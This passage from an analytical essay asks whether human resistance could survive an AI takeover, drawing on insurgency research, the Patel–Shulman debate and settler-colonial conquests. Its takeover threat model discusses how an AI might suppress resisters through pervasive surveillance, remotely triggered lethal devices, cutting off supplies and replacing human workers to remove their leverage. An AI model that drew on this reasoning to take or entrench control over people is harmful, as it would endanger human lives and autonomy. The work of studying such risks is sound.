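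In the same study, high ground made no significant difference to who won, which counts against the popular hope that resisters could hold out in the mountains and prevail, and against one of Clausewitz's five conditions. After 1918, a state's share of the world's military and economic power no longer predicted victory, which is encouraging for resisters if taken at face value. But the finding on outside support is among the strongest in the study, and after a takeover no group of resisters would have any.

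Ben Connable and Martin Libicki reached a similar view of outside help in *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does much of its work for the military. They found that insurgents usually lose when a foreign state stops sponsoring them. They also found that modern insurgencies last about ten years, with the government's chances improving slightly over time. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, the study also concluded that insurgents need sanctuary as well as outside support, and that governments tend to outlast insurgents because governments are stronger and better organised.

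The ten-year figure is a poor guide to an AI takeover, though it is the one people are most likely to apply. It describes movements that had already grown large enough to count as insurgencies, usually against governments with limited means. It doesn't measure how long a typical group lasts after it forms.

Christopher Paul and three colleagues at RAND studied how governments defeat insurgencies. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010) covered 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. The best single predictor of a government victory was its ability to cut off the insurgents' tangible support (recruits, equipment and money). Popular support mattered too, but less. *Paths to Victory* (2013) added 41 cases to cover all 71 insurgencies that had begun and ended since the Second World War.

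In the 30-case study, the balance between selected good and bad government practices correctly predicted every outcome. This perfect record is grounds for more suspicion, because researchers who know who won and can choose among many practices can nearly always find a combination that fits 30 wars. The finding about tangible support is more believable because it matches what Lyall and Wilson found using different cases and a different method. It also suggests that an AI could defeat resisters without changing anyone's mind, if it could stop them from getting food, weapons and new members.

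### The dispute over occupied France

German-occupied France is one of the few places where researchers have compared neighbouring communities in detail. After the armistice of June 1940, Germany ruled the north and the Atlantic coast directly. Marshal Pétain's French government, based at Vichy, administered the rest until German troops moved in in November 1942. A demarcation line separated the two zones.

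Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, treated this line as a natural experiment. They argued that its exact position was arbitrary at the local level, so villages just north and south of it differed only in who governed them. Any sharp difference in resistance at the line would then come from the type of rule. They found less resistance on the Vichy side and concluded that an occupier can reduce resistance by letting local people govern. They reasoned that groups given power had less reason to fight, while groups shut out of it had more.

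In *Lines of Demarcation* (2016), Kocher and Monteiro examined the history of the line and rejected the premise. The Germans had drawn the line to keep strategically important railways on their own side. Much of what Ferwerda and Miller counted as resistance was sabotage, and saboteurs attack railways. On this account, the German zone had more sabotage near the line because it had more important railways to attack.

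Kocher and Monteiro also assembled better data. A French historical committee had spent decades recording wartime events on about 160,000 file cards, which nobody had analysed systematically. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, several dozen French-speaking assistants read every card and recorded the date, place and type of each violent event. Kocher and Monteiro concluded that strategic railways, not the type of rule, explained the difference between the zones. Ferwerda and Miller have replied, but the criticism is serious because a natural experiment depends on the claim that chance assigned the treatment.

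If Ferwerda and Miller are right, an AI that governed people could keep the peace with fairly little effort by ruling through existing human governments. If Kocher and Monteiro are right, ruling this way might not help much, and the amount of sabotage would depend on how much valuable equipment the AI left within people's reach. Either way, the number of attacks in a place is a poor measure of how many people there want to resist.

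France is also a good test of the idea that national feeling makes people fight a foreign ruler. The French had a strong national identity and remembered defeating Germany in the First World War. Yet Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, found that competition between French political groups and the international situation kept nationalism from producing general resistance. Some nationalists acquiesced, and others actively collaborated.

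The historian Robert Paxton estimated in *Vichy France* (1972) that about 2 percent of French adults were active resisters and that perhaps 10 percent were willing to read an underground newspaper. His estimate of active resisters relies on official recognition after the war, which some people obtained without having done much and others never applied for. Many of those he counted had joined late, when an Allied victory looked likely.

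Even so, 2 percent is 200 times one in ten thousand, a rate that would still leave many resisters worldwide. France therefore supports persistence in its weakest form, since hundreds of thousands of people resisted even though most of the country went along with the occupier. It also shows that a conqueror can run a large country for years with almost everyone still at work. If an AI needed human labour, the behaviour of the other 98 percent might matter more than the resistance.

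### Whether indiscriminate violence provokes or suppresses resistance

A superior AI might kill people without distinguishing resisters from bystanders. Many people assume that this would backfire, because survivors who lost relatives would have a motive to fight and would not be safe even if they stayed out of it. The two best-known statistical tests of this assumption have conflicting results.

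In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Lyall matched Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell, and compared insurgent attacks before and after. Attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others, and deadlier or more destructive shelling did not provoke more retaliation. The design depends on his argument that much of the shelling was close to random, since soldiers fired at irregular times and sometimes while drunk. The comparison would be less reliable if the Russians chose villages for reasons that he could not observe.

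Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas reached the opposite conclusion about American bombing in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). They used the American military's regular ratings of who controlled each hamlet in South Vietnam, and found that bombing shifted control toward the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Because pilots bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong, the researchers compared hamlets with similar histories and used statistical methods to try to isolate the effect of the bombs. The result held up, but they still had to trust ratings from one side in the war.

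The studies may disagree partly because Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas measured control. Insurgents who fully control a village have few enemies there to attack, so attacks can fall even as insurgents gain ground. Chechnya was also much smaller than South Vietnam, and Russia had recruited local allies there. The Viet Cong had an organised administration ready to take in people whom the bombing had driven away from the government.

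These two studies don't establish a general rule that brutality creates resistance, or that brutality works, so they are a weak basis for predicting an AI's difficulties. Both describe violence by armies that wanted villagers alive and obedient at the end of the war, and neither includes a campaign to kill everyone. How well resistance movements keep functioning under repression is still an open research question. *Understanding Resilience in Anti-Occupation Resistance Movements*, from the terrorism research consortium START, announces a new project on this question led by START's Louis Wasser.

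### The populations missing from the data

Datasets of insurgencies leave out populations that never rose, so they exaggerate how often resistance persists. Suppose that conquerors defeat 100 populations. Seventy never organise any resistance, ten rise and lose within a few months, and twenty fight long guerrilla wars, eight of which end in victory or concessions. A dataset that requires 1,000 battle deaths would probably contain only the last twenty. In that dataset, resistance typically lasts for years and ends in victory or concessions 40 percent of the time, but the rate among all 100 defeated populations is 8 percent.

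These numbers are invented, but real datasets have the same gap. Japan in 1945 does not appear in a list of insurgencies, and the German Werwolf would probably not meet Lyall and Wilson's threshold. Adding such cases would lower the estimated frequency of resistance but leave the data on the wars already included unchanged.

Populations can also be missing from the data because the victor destroyed them. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that their 105 cases from before 1900 are surely an undercount, especially where states wiped out insurgents along with their societies. They note that adding these cases would strengthen their argument, since nineteenth-century states would have even more victories. The omission is a bigger problem for the question of AI, because the missing wars are those in which the stronger side was least interested in keeping people alive.

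Although the datasets overstate how often defeated populations sustain a war, they may understate how often somebody holds out. They also miss resistance that lasts because it is too small for anyone to stamp out. A few dozen people hiding in a forest for twenty years, for example, would never reach the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

### Opponents unlike any in the data

In every war in these studies, as in the famous cases, the stronger side was a human state with limited aims. Even with a complete dataset, a statistical pattern that is reliable for such wars can fail badly outside them.

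The results on mechanisation are easy to misapply to an AI. The most mechanised armies in Lyall and Wilson's data still had at least eleven soldiers for every vehicle. An AI's army might have none, and extending their trend line that far would imply that it was almost certain to lose. But they attribute the trend to machines cutting human soldiers off from information about the population, so we could infer little from it about an AI whose machines collected that information themselves. Their finding that power stopped predicting victory after 1918 is also a poor guide, because no state in the data held more than a fraction of the world's power, while a takeover would give the AI effectively all of it.

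The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan because their leaders decided that the war was no longer worth fighting, although their armies could have continued. The data in these studies mostly record how often human governments made that decision, and an AI with different aims might never face it.

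## Theories of why weaker resisters survive, tested on an AI

Statistics on past insurgencies are a poor basis for predicting the outcome of a war against a superior AI, but the explanations of why weaker resisters survived may still apply if the AI shares the weaknesses of past conquerors. Four especially common explanations are that the stronger side tires of the war, cannot tell fighters from civilians, needs people's obedience, or cannot reach the places where fighters rest and get supplies.

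### Unequal stakes and a public that tires

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there but still lost. The United States later failed in Vietnam with 500,000. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, looked for the reason in the stronger country's politics.

He started from the fact that the insurgents could not invade France or America. The war was total for the insurgents, because everything they had was at stake, but limited for their opponent. Even at the peak in 1968, the American force in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. A total war takes priority over everything else, while a limited war has to compete with welfare spending, low taxes and politicians' careers. As a limited war does more harm to the country fighting it, more people there turn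 against it, and the dispute over the war adds to the harm.

Insurgents can therefore win without winning battles. As Henry Kissinger put it in 1969, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but their defeat left the French government politically unable to continue the war. The communists lost heavily in the Tet offensive of 1968, but Washington then turned down its generals' request for another 200,000 men, the first such refusal.

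The countries that gave up in Mack's cases were mostly democracies, while the Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack attributed the Soviet successes partly to how much those countries mattered to Soviet security. He thought closed governments also had internal disputes over resources, though mainly within the elite, citing Portugal, a dictatorship fighting three colonial wars in Africa. Portuguese officers overthrew the regime in 1974, just after he finished the article, and the new government stopped insisting on keeping the colonies. So the mechanism requires a stronger side that can survive losing and that includes people, not necessarily voters, who want to use the resources for something else and have the power to end the war.

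A single AI with one set of aims would contain no such people. Many AIs acting together might disagree about how much effort a human rebellion deserved, and this is probably the best chance for the mechanism to work. It could also work if the AI used human troops. Late in the Vietnam War, some American soldiers mutinied, deserted and murdered officers who sent them on dangerous patrols. People fighting for an AI could behave the same way, though machines need not.

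A superior AI might not regard the war as limited either. Mack observed that European settlers in Africa could be harder to beat than the much stronger countries they came from, because the settlers were fighting for their own survival and used force with almost no restraint. An AI would also be fighting for survival if people could still destroy its computers or build a rival to it. But rulers in that position can still lose. White rule ended in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994, though both governments had depended on foreign trade and on the labour of the people they ruled.

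If the AI did see the war as a minor matter, resisters might persuade it to stop by making the war use more resources than it was worth. They would gain much less from this than the Vietnamese communists did. The American withdrawal let the communists take a whole country, whereas an AI that called off a hunt would still control everything outside the hills where its targets were hiding. Kissinger's maxim applies to an army that loses if it fails to win, but an AI could leave a stalemate alone for decades while its industry grew. Unequal stakes might therefore help some resisters survive, but would rarely give them any influence over what the AI did elsewhere.

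People must also think fighting is a realistic alternative to giving in. According to Mack, most people in occupied Europe did not think so until Germany began to lose. He expected the exceptions to be movements whose ideology promised victory in a long war. People who had watched an AI defeat every army on Earth would find that promise harder to believe.

### Fighters who hide among civilians

The second theory concerns what the stronger side knows. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) calls the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians the identification problem. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with insurgents. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas.

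Civilians often know who the fighters are, so the fighters' survival depends heavily on whether civilians inform on them. Kalyvas doubts that political sympathies decide this. In one account from Vietnam, a rice farmer could find himself at a communist rally at midnight and voting in a government election the next morning, with each side counting him as a supporter. Who controls the area matters more, because an informer's neighbours may denounce him to the other side.

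This predicts that hardly anyone will inform where the two sides are evenly matched, because informing is too dangerous. Where one side is dominant but the other can still operate, people will inform, and the dominant side can kill selectively. Where one side has total control, few people will risk being disloyal, because everyone knows that side can detect disloyalty directly.

An army without good information can punish whole communities instead. Kalyvas argues that this usually backfires, because people who obey are then no safer than people who rebel, and they turn to anyone who can protect them. Even the German army in Greece partly changed its methods after its troops killed more than 1,300 villagers in a wave of reprisals in December 1943. It told commanders to look for the actual attackers first, and it came to rely on Greek auxiliaries who knew the area.

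Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence usually backfires, but he makes an exception where one side is vastly stronger, since rebels who can't protect anyone give civilians no safer choice. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* adds that indiscriminate violence takes far fewer resources than selective violence. The exception may partly explain the conflicting results from Chechnya and Vietnam. It is bad news for resisters after an AI takeover, when the imbalance would be greater than in any war he studied.

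The difficulty of identifying resisters protects them only if the stronger side wants to spare the people around them. A superior AI that wanted workers would have reason to distinguish a saboteur from the rest of a factory's staff, but one that wanted only the land under a town would not need to know which inhabitants were fighters.

The problem also depends on the stronger side needing people to give it information. Kalyvas lists three sources of information: physical evidence such as photographs and captured documents, coercion, and what people volunteer. He rated physical evidence as fairly unhelpful in contested areas because it takes advanced technology to collect and is hard to interpret. A superior AI would have ample technology and capacity to interpret the evidence, and fear of a neighbour's revenge, which can silence informants, would not affect its cameras. Cameras would still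 miss a good deal. It would be hard to tell from footage, for example, whether a farmer putting food in a barn was storing it or leaving it for guerrillas.

An AI could use informers as well, and it could reward them with food, medicine or safety. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to direct German action. Groups with no common command have some protection, because a traitor can give away only the people he knows. Whether that is enough depends on how fast members are captured compared with how fast new ones join, which researchers can explore with mathematical models.

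### Patel and Shulman on the Taliban

Dwarkesh Patel and Carl Shulman argued about insurgency in June 2023. Patel pointed out that the Taliban had beaten the Americans with rifles 50 or 60 years old, despite suffering more deaths, and that the Viet Cong had also won with old technology and a very poor society behind them. He asked whether this showed that better technology isn't necessarily decisive.

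Shulman replied that in both wars American technology could destroy any fixed position and kill anywhere. But because of the ethical, legal and reputational limits on their conduct, the occupiers "could not trivially suppress insurgency and local person-to-person violence". He thought an AI would be overwhelmingly strong at suppressing both. It would have abundant mental labour to go through audio and video and work out what a particular person was doing, and the world's billions of smartphones already contain enough cameras and microphones to monitor everyone alive.

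Shulman then described how this could work once a government had surrendered and the AI had command of the sky. To control an individual, the AI would need only a camera and microphone nearby and the ability to use force against that person. He cited the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* discusses devices containing a poison injector or an explosive that an AI could trigger remotely. If people had to carry such devices, the AI would detect any rebellion at once and kill the rebels. It could use satellites and other sensors to track down people without devices, who would die or submit. Shulman concluded that insurgency is not the way to avoid an AI takeover, that no John Connor (the resistance leader in the *Terminator* films) could come from behind to win, and that people would have to stop a takeover much earlier.

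Patel accepted that the limits were important. He said that if winning had been the only goal, the United States could have used nuclear weapons on Afghanistan or Vietnam and would technically have won.

The claim about restraint is only partly convincing. The Soviet army in Afghanistan and the German army in Yugoslavia had far fewer scruples than the Americans, and both failed to suppress the resistance. Both also faced opponents armed by foreign powers, and Germany was fighting for its survival elsewhere. Still, removing the limits on an occupier's conduct is evidently not enough to defeat an insurgency. Shulman's case therefore depends mainly on information, where an AI would have the larger advantage over past occupiers.

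The argument about smartphones depends on people keeping them. Resisters could throw theirs away, and survivors of a ruined city might have no way to charge them. Someone without a phone might attract attention in a society where everyone else carried one, but not in a region without electricity. The lethal devices are a bigger problem for the argument, because the AI would need most of the control they are supposed to provide before it could fit them to billions of people. It would have to manufacture them, reach everyone in person and overcome anyone who objected. Human authorities who had surrendered could fit the devices for it, but not in places they no longer governed.

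People outside the system of devices would have only the satellites and sensors to fear, and Shulman doesn't estimate how long the search would take or how many people it would miss. Control of the sky makes open movement dangerous, but it doesn't by itself reveal who is in a cellar, a mine or a dense forest. The performance of real surveillance systems in recent wars is better evidence here than the general claim that the AI would have enough sensors.

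He also says little about why the AI would go to this trouble. It has a clear reason if it is governing people or considers them a threat. But if resisters are harmless, policing them uses machines that could be doing something else, even if it takes few resources. Shulman's main conclusion, that insurgency fails, could still be right even if many insurgents live to old age, because people the AI doesn't bother to find have not reversed its takeover.

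### Rulers who need obedience

The third theory is that a ruler is weak because he depends on his own staff and subjects. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1548, La Boétie argued that a chain of self-interest keeps a tyrant in place, rather than guards and weapons. Half a dozen favourites profit from the tyrant, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more under the six hundred. La Boétie held that if people stopped serving the tyrant, he would fall without anyone striking him.

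The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a theory of nonviolent resistance. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

1. authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command
2. the number of people who obey and help
3. their skills and knowledge
4. habits of obedience and shared beliefs
5. property, money, transport and other material resources
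6. the ability to punish

All six of Sharp's sources of power depend on cooperation. Even punishment does, because rulers need police and soldiers to carry it out, and they can become lax or mutiny. Sharp also argues that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. If workers strike and clerks ignore instructions for long enough, the ruler has no more power than an ordinary person.

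Sharp says that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people disobey, how many institutions refuse to cooperate, and how far the rulers depend on them. That dependence matters most when the ruler is an AI. A human ruler can never reduce it to zero, but a superior AI could, by replacing clerks with software, workers with robots and soldiers with armed machines. Sharp expected more detailed control to require more human help, whereas an AI's control could become more detailed while it needed less. The idea that power derives from violence, which Sharp called false, would be nearly true of a self-sufficient AI.

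Under this theory, people have leverage before that point. Shulman suggests that rival human factions, each pursuing its own interests, might do much of the work of subjugating humanity. If he is right, the AI would depend on human allies as well as workers. Those allies could change sides, but they would have to realise in time that the AI would soon stop needing them.

Decentralized resistance is also badly suited to using this leverage. Sharp argues that a population without independent organisations usually can't resist effectively, because the rulers can deal with people one at a time. Noncooperation works when many people stop work at once, generally through unions, churches, towns or other bodies that can act together. Scattered guerrilla bands are good at surviving, but they would struggle to organise a general strike. The people with the most leverage over an AI would probably be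 those still working for it, who would also be the easiest for it to watch.

#### When conquerors need cooperation

Evidence from modern wars supports the view that a conqueror's need for cooperation is a weakness. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan examined 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The strong side failed in 39 percent of them, according to the University of Georgia press release *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*. The most important factor was whether the strong side could get what it wanted by force alone or needed the other side to cooperate. Sullivan's model gave the United States an almost 70 percent chance of removing Saddam Hussein's government and a just under 26 percent chance of keeping a new one in power. The model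 correctly predicted about 80 percent of the outcomes, a moderate improvement on the roughly 61 percent that would come from predicting success every time.

*Patricia L. Sullivan*, a profile of Sullivan's research, gives results from a related paper. Interventions with aims that force alone could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75 percent succeeded. Those that needed the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieved their main aim. For an AI, displacing people would be the first kind of aim and governing them would be the second. Hunting down resisters is harder to classify. Sullivan argues that others will replace insurgents who die unless the population stops supporting the insurgency. An AI that hunted resisters but left the population in place would therefore still need some compliance.

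Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, applies similar reasoning to AI in his November 2025 article *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He expects a country that developed artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across a wide range of tasks) to gain a military advantage, but argues that it would still face political limits on what its army could achieve. The United States had ample military strength in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it preferred there.

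He also doubts that AI propaganda could solve the problem. He argues that even a perfectly worded message would not make soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. If people believed that messages favourable to the enemy came from its AI, their suspicion would probably strengthen nationalist resistance and make conquered territory harder to govern. Shulman, who is much less hopeful about insurgency, agrees that people are often hard to persuade and that propaganda is not all-powerful.

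Weisiger writes about states armed with AI, which limits how far his argument applies to a superior AI. A state that conquers a country normally wants a friendly government there, and local people have to run it. A superior AI that wanted the same thing would face the same difficulty. An AI that wanted only the country's copper could skip setting up a friendly government, the task at which the United States failed.

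His point about suspicion depends less on who the conqueror is. Distrust could help resistance persist by leading people to ignore orders to surrender. But they would have equal reason to distrust a call to rise up, since it might be a trap, and groups without a common command would find such a call especially hard to check. So suspicion could leave very few people who dare to act together, even if it leads many to refuse to submit.

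#### When conquerors can do without the locals

German-occupied Belarus shows how a conqueror may behave when it needs the locals less. *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence* (Zhukov, 2017) uses archival records to examine why the German army was so much more brutal in some districts than in others. In Liozno it destroyed 210 villages and killed 8,097 people. In Stowbtsy, which had a similar population, terrain and position on the railways, it destroyed 12 villages and killed 349.

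Zhukov's explanation is that an army supplied from outside has less reason to keep the local people alive. When Soviet partisans attacked German personnel, the Germans took revenge on civilians. Where the partisans concentrated on the railways, the Germans carried out fewer reprisals, burned fewer houses and killed fewer people. The sabotage tied up troops in guarding and repairing track and made the army need local labour, so peasants whom the Germans might otherwise have killed became more useful as railway workers. The partisans' targets were not assigned at random, but the result held when Zhukov used several statistical methods to account for that.

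An AI whose own machines supplied everything it needed would be the extreme case of an occupier with outside resources. Zhukov thought nothing from outside could replace information from local informants, but good enough sensors might. Sabotage helped civilians in Belarus because they could repair the damage, but if robots did the repairs, an attack on a power line might give the AI a reason to remove everyone who lived near it.

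### Sanctuary and outside supply

The fourth explanation of why stronger armies fail to finish off weaker fighters is that the fighters can rest and rearm out of reach, which lets them choose when to fight. Mack describes three forms of protection: a friendly population, the anonymity of a city, and mountains or forests combined with supplies from outside. His example of the third is the Ho Chi Minh Trail, which North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Lyall and Wilson's figures also suggest that outside support matters a great deal.

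A border protects fighters only if something prevents the enemy from crossing it in force. The United States held back from invading Pakistan to destroy the Taliban's leadership because Pakistan had nuclear weapons and its roads carried supplies to American troops in Afghanistan. After a takeover, no state would be left to deter the AI from crossing a border.

A remote mountain valley can hide resisters, but it can't supply them with ammunition, antibiotics or spare parts. Like the Baltic Forest Brothers, survivors of a takeover could start with leftover weapons, and they might also find large stocks of tools. But these would run out or wear out, and survivors would struggle to make modern replacements without factories. They could go on living in the valley long after they had lost the means to attack anything outside it.

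Conflict among AIs is the one plausible source of new outside help. If several AIs carried out a takeover and then came into conflict, one might shelter or arm people to weaken another, much as states sponsor insurgents against their rivals. This is speculation by analogy, and insurgents often lose after a sponsor drops them. An AI would have no obvious reason to keep supporting people after it made peace with its rival.

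An AI that ignored people would give them a sanctuary without meaning to, for as long as it had no use for the land.

### How the mechanisms fare under each policy

The table applies each mechanism to an AI that governs, hunts, ignores or displaces people. The judgments are extrapolations from human wars, so they are least certain where the AI's motives would matter most.

| Mechanism | Governs | Hunts | Ignores | Displaces |
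|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal stakes | Weak, unless AIs disagree or human helpers tire | Weak, especially if the AI sees people as a threat | Irrelevant, because there is no campaign to abandon | Weak, unless resistance costs more than the land is worth |
| Information | Survives in part, where sensors leave gaps | Survives in part, if the AI wants to spare other people nearby | Unnecessary, because nobody is searching | Fails, because the AI need not tell fighters from civilians |
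| Consent | Survives until AI self-sufficiency | Survives only if people do some of the hunting | Fails, because the AI wants nothing from them | Fails, unless people do some of the work |
| Sanctuary and outside supply | Remote land only, with little supply | Remote land only, until the AI searches it | Survives as neglect, with little supply | Shrinks as the AI's industry expands |

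## Conquests in which the conqueror did not need the population

Nearly all the conquerors discussed so far wanted living subjects. Some settlers and empires wanted land but did not need the people on it, and their wars are the closest human precedent for an AI that displaces people.

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe gave the best-known account of how settler colonies differ from other colonies in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). The rulers of a colony such as British India lived off the labour and taxes of its people. Settlers came for land and meant to stay, so the people already living there were in the way. Wolfe argued that settler societies therefore tend to eliminate the native population as a people. He distinguished this from genocide because settlers could also do it by forcing people onto reservations or absorbing them into settler society.

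At first, settlers generally tried to get natives to work for them, according to *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013), but they soon gave up except in a few industries, such as Andean mining and Australian cattle ranching. It was unwise to rely on people they were trying to get rid of, and enslaved natives could escape to friends nearby. So settlers brought in slaves, convicts or indentured workers from elsewhere. The French founder of New Orleans proposed trading local Native Americans for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean. The Native Americans would struggle to get home from an island, and he thought fear of the Native Americans around New Orleans would discourage the Africans from escaping.

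An AI could go through the same stages, with robots as the imported workers. It would also have a similar reason to hurry, because the more damage human workers could do by striking or breaking machines, the more it would gain from replacing them. People who used their leverage over an AI before it became self-sufficient might therefore lose that leverage sooner.

### The Great Plains

When the American Civil War ended in 1865, the Lakotas, Cheyennes, Comanches and other nations still lived independently on the Great Plains, mostly by hunting bison. Native peoples farther east had often been able to withdraw to land that settlers did not yet want. *Winning the West*, by the U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History, points out that this was becoming impossible by 1865.

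The Plains nations won several campaigns. From 1866 to 1868 the Lakota leader Red Cloud and his allies fought the Army along the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields, and forced it to abandon its forts there. But the transcontinental railway, finished in 1869, gave travellers another way to Montana, so the Army would not have needed the forts for long. In June 1876 Lakotas and Cheyennes killed more than 260 soldiers at the Little Bighorn, but most of the victors surrendered within a year.

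The Lakota leader Sitting Bull took his followers into Canada, where the American army could not pursue them. He came back and surrendered in 1881 because the bison were disappearing there too and the Canadian government would not feed his people.

Taylor (2007), in *Buffalo Hunt*, estimates that hunters killed the last 10 to 15 million bison on the Plains in little more than ten years. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, give a lower starting figure of nearly 8 million but describe a similar collapse. Taylor explains that a new tanning method turned previously useless hides into valuable leather. Anyone could hunt, and the world price of hides did not fall as more of them reached the market, so nothing discouraged hunters from killing the rest. Some American generals welcomed the slaughter because it weakened their enemies, but on this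 account the leather trade would have caused it anyway.

The southern bison herds were destroyed first. In 1874 Comanches, Kiowas and Cheyennes went to war as hide hunters moved into their country. That September, cavalry surprised a large camp in Palo Duro Canyon in Texas. The soldiers killed only a handful of people, but they burned the winter food and shot more than a thousand captured horses. The last large Comanche band surrendered the following June. General Philip Sheridan, who planned the war, called it the most successful Indian campaign the country had fought, according to American Heritage's *Prelude To War*.

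Resistance on the Plains lasted about 25 years after the Civil War, but the United States bore its losses easily. The army had only about 28,000 men in 1874. According to Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict*, in all its wars with Native Americans through the end of the century, the army fought over 1,500 battles and skirmishes and acknowledged just over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. An old government estimate that Access Genealogy reproduces puts white deaths in these wars at about 19,000, including civilians. Meanwhile, the American population grew from under 4 million in 1790 to about 63 million in 1890.

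Wooster adds that many Native economies could not supply a long war, and the loss of the bison made this much worse. The loss also did lasting harm to the survivors. Feir and her colleagues compared nations that had relied on bison with nations that never had. In the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison-reliant nations, and their income per person is still 28 percent lower. People who lose their livelihood to a conqueror's industry may therefore be unable to rebuild their strength and fight later, even if the conqueror leaves them alone.

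### Tasmania's Black War

In Tasmania the colonists failed to catch the resisters, but the resisters still lost. British settlers had arrived in 1803, and in the 1820s they and their sheep spread quickly across the island's eastern grasslands, where probably about a thousand Aboriginal people lived. From about 1824 small Aboriginal bands raided farms with spears and fire, killing more than 200 colonists over the next seven years. Colonists killed several hundred Aboriginal people, often by attacking their camps at night.

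In October 1830 the governor sent out the Black Line, a cordon of about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers meant to sweep the bands into a peninsula. Nearly one in ten of the colonists took part. In about seven weeks, at a cost of about £30,000, they captured two people and shot two others.

The last hostile bands in eastern Tasmania surrendered at the end of 1831 to George Augustus Robinson, a builder who travelled with Aboriginal envoys and promised the bands protection. Together the bands numbered fewer than thirty people, including one child. The government exiled them and most other Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island. Of the roughly 200 people it sent there, only 47 were alive when it closed the settlement in 1847. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend mainly from women who had lived with sealers or settlers.

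The resistance was effective for its size. The bands terrified the colony, emptied some farms and made the government spend heavily. The Black Line is good evidence that people who know the country can evade a very large search. But the bands could not replace their dead, and ships kept bringing more settlers.

### The Qing destruction of the Dzungars

The Dzungars were western Mongols whose empire lay mostly in what is now northern Xinjiang. They fought China's Qing dynasty on and off from 1690 and destroyed a Qing army in 1731. In 1755, while their nobles were fighting over the succession, the Qing conquered them within months.

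The Qianlong Emperor first planned to govern the Dzungars through four khans of their own. Amursana, a Dzungar prince who had guided the invading army, wanted to rule them all and rebelled before the year was out. Qianlong then ordered his generals to kill the able-bodied men and give the women and children to his soldiers and allies as servants. The Chinese historian Wei Yuan, writing in the following century, estimated that of some 600,000 Dzungars, 40 percent died of smallpox, the army killed 30 percent, and 20 percent fled to the Russians or the Kazakhs. Amursana reached Siberia and died there of smallpox in 1757. The Qing settled the empty grasslands with soldiers, farmers and herders from elsewhere.

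Organised resistance lasted about three years after the conquest. The campaigns probably cost the Qing more than 20 million taels of silver, roughly half a year's revenue, which they could afford. The revolt changed Qing policy, but disastrously for the rebels. Qianlong had been willing to govern the Dzungars, but once they became troublesome he could do without them, because he had other people to settle on the land. An AI that had become self-sufficient while it was still governing people would be in much the same position.

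### German South West Africa

The war in German South West Africa, now Namibia, fits Wolfe's theory less well because the German settlers wanted African workers as well as land and cattle. The Herero rose in January 1904. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, warned that destroying them would be an economic mistake, since the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. The German government gave command to General Lothar von Trotha, who defeated the Herero at the Waterberg in August, drove them into a desert and blocked the way back to water. In October he ordered his troops to shoot every Herero man found in the colony and to drive away the women and children.

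The German government made him withdraw the order in December, and the army put survivors into forced labour camps, where many thousands died. A count in 1911 found about 15,000 Herero, down from perhaps 80,000 before the war. The need for labour probably saved some of the Herero, but not most of them.

The Nama, who lived farther south, rose in October 1904 and fought more effectively. They never had more than about 2,000 fighters, but they split into mounted bands that kept fighting for more than two years, and the last of them held out across the British border until about 1908. Germany sent more than 14,000 soldiers to a colony with fewer than 5,000 white settlers and spent nearly 600 million marks. In December 1906 a majority in the German parliament refused to vote more money for the war. The refusal resembles the start of Mack's mechanism, in which the stronger country tires of a small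 war, but the chancellor called an election and the voters returned a majority that supported him. About half the Nama died. German rule ended only in 1915, when South African troops invaded during the First World War.

### Nations that held settlers back

These cases may make the outcome look too certain. In *Indigenous Continent* (2022), the historian Pekka Hämäläinen argues that Native nations controlled most of North America until well into the nineteenth century, despite what European maps showed. His earlier book *The Comanche Empire* (2008) describes how the Comanches dominated the southern Plains from about 1750 to 1850. They raided Spanish and later Mexican settlements for horses and captives, traded both across a wide region, and collected gifts from officials who wanted peace.

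Wooster points out that Native nations won their greatest victories over the United States in 1790 and 1791, long before the Little Bighorn, when a coalition north of the Ohio River defeated expeditions led first by Josiah Harmar and then by Arthur St. Clair. According to *Named Campaigns*, Harmar had 320 regular soldiers and 1,000 militiamen, and it took a third expedition to open the region to settlers. That expedition won at Fallen Timbers in 1794.

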